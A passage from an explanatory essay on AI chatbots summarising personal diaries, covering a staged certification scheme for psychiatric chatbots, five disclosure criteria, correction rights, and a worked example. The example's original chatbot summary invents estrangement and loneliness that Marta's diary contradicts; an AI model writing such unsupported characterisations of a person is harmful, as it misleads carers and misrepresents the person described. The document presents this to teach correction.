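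Dunivin and colleagues also interviewed five chatbots in November 2024. The chatbots described sensible principles but applied them inconsistently and sometimes offered only general statements about fairness. A chatbot's account of its principles is weak evidence of how it will summarise a diary. No one has yet compared a model trained on these rules with one that wasn't, though Dunivin and colleagues suggest doing so in real workplaces. The rules are also limited in practice because the user is often not the person described, and a care worker can't always answer the questions that Marta could.

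### Certification in stages

The certification scheme that Garcia and colleagues propose for psychiatric chatbots, which they call dynamic contextual certification, has four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pilot | Clinicians supervise the chatbot closely in a low-risk setting and log conversations to find where it stops being suitable | Support with cognitive behavioural therapy for mild depression |
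| 2. Targeted expansion | Trained overseers test it with a similar group, without assuming that earlier results carry over | From chronic depression to depression with anxiety |
| 3. Conditional general use | More people get access, but only for uses and groups that have passed | Public access for specified conditions |
| 4. Continuous monitoring | Overseers test again after model updates or changes in use, and withdraw approval if harm appears | A new pilot before adolescents with mood problems use it |

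The scheme is based on drug regulation, where approval for one illness doesn't extend to another and regulators can withdraw it. Nobody has tested the scheme on a chatbot. For the third stage, Garcia and colleagues leave open how to coordinate everyone involved and how to correct a model when no one fully understands why it failed.

They also consider the objection that so much caution would delay help for many people to protect a few. They answer that about 23 percent of Americans had some form of mental illness in 2022, so even a fraction of them is a large group. This is a fair reply about the number of people at risk, but delay also harms people, and starting with mild conditions means that the most atypical patients wait longest. Certification by group can also miss a patient who is unusual within the group, which is why the fourth stage matters. That stage depends on keeping records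 of conversations, so patients must again give up some privacy for safety.

### Five disclosure criteria

Ruttenberg proposes five criteria for honest AI in digital mental health. The last column applies them to the council's diary summaries:

| Criterion | What it requires | What the council might do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope clarity | State what developers did not design or validate the system to do | Warn care workers not to use summaries to assess mental health |
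| Population-limit disclosure | State whose data developers used for training and testing, and for whom they expect worse results | Report that few people in the test lived alone |
| Uncertainty communication | Explain in plain words what the system doesn't know | Note that Marta's diary has no winter entries |
| Role integrity | Don't present the system as a clinician or therapist | Call the output a diary summary, not a wellbeing assessment |
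| Participatory co-development | Give affected people a real part in setting standards, beyond consultation | Let residents help decide which errors are unacceptable |

An auditor could check most of this from documents and the product's interface. Ruttenberg suggests checking role integrity by comparing marketing claims with a written statement of what the system does. Organisations could document co-development by using an existing checklist for reporting public involvement and recording how people's advice changed the design.

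These criteria are also a proposal, and Ruttenberg lists their effect on neurodivergent users as a subject for research. Disclosure helps only if a care worker reads the warning and treats the summary with more caution, because the summary itself stays the same. A warning on every page soon becomes easy to ignore. A specific note that Marta's winter is missing is more likely to prompt a question than a general statement that AI makes mistakes.

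### Seeing and correcting a description

Marta can catch errors that no one else can, but only if she sees the summary. European Union data protection law gives people the right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them and to have inaccurate data corrected. A sentence like "Marta withdraws from her family" is harder to get corrected than a wrong date of birth, because a care worker may regard it as a professional opinion.

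In the workplace study of communication styles, employees corrected some of the model's ratings and some of their own, so the person described isn't always right. Other people are too ill, too trusting or too dependent on a service to object. When someone does object, the record could keep the disputed sentence next to their reply, clearly marked, so that the next reader sees both. But the council should remove any claim that the diary contradicts.

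### A summary rewritten

Suppose Marta's diary contains these entries:

- **20 December:** "Eva asked about Christmas again. I said I don't like the idea at all. She laughed and we fixed lunch for the 28th."
- **25 December:** "Walked the coast all day, nobody about. Best day of the year."
- **28 December:** "Lunch with both my sisters. Stayed until dark."

A chatbot summarises them like this:

> Marta is increasingly estranged from her sisters. She rejects their invitations harshly and spends Christmas alone, which points to loneliness. She would benefit from more social contact.

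The care worker asks for a passage to support each claim:

| Claim | What the diary contains | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Increasingly estranged | No sign of a change, and a long lunch on 28 December | Remove it and add the lunch |
| Rejects invitations harshly | A direct refusal, followed by a laugh | Quote it and give both interpretations |
| Loneliness | No mention of it, and "best day of the year" | Remove it and quote her |
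| Would benefit from more contact | Nothing about wanting more company | Replace it with a question for Marta |

The new version reads:

> Marta turned down Christmas with her sisters, telling Eva, "I don't like the idea at all" (20 December). She walked alone along the coast and called it the "best day of the year" (25 December). Three days later she had lunch with both sisters and stayed until dark (28 December). Her refusal was probably direct rather than harsh, since Eva laughed and they arranged the lunch in the same conversation. The diary doesn't mention loneliness. A reader could ask Marta whether she would like more company.

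The new summary is about three times as long as the first, and the care worker had to read the diary to check it. If Marta had written about weeks of regret in January, the summary would have included it under the same rules. When the care worker shows her the new version, Marta explains that she and her sisters agreed years ago to meet after Christmas instead. The care worker adds this as Marta's statement, with the date, because it isn't in the diary.
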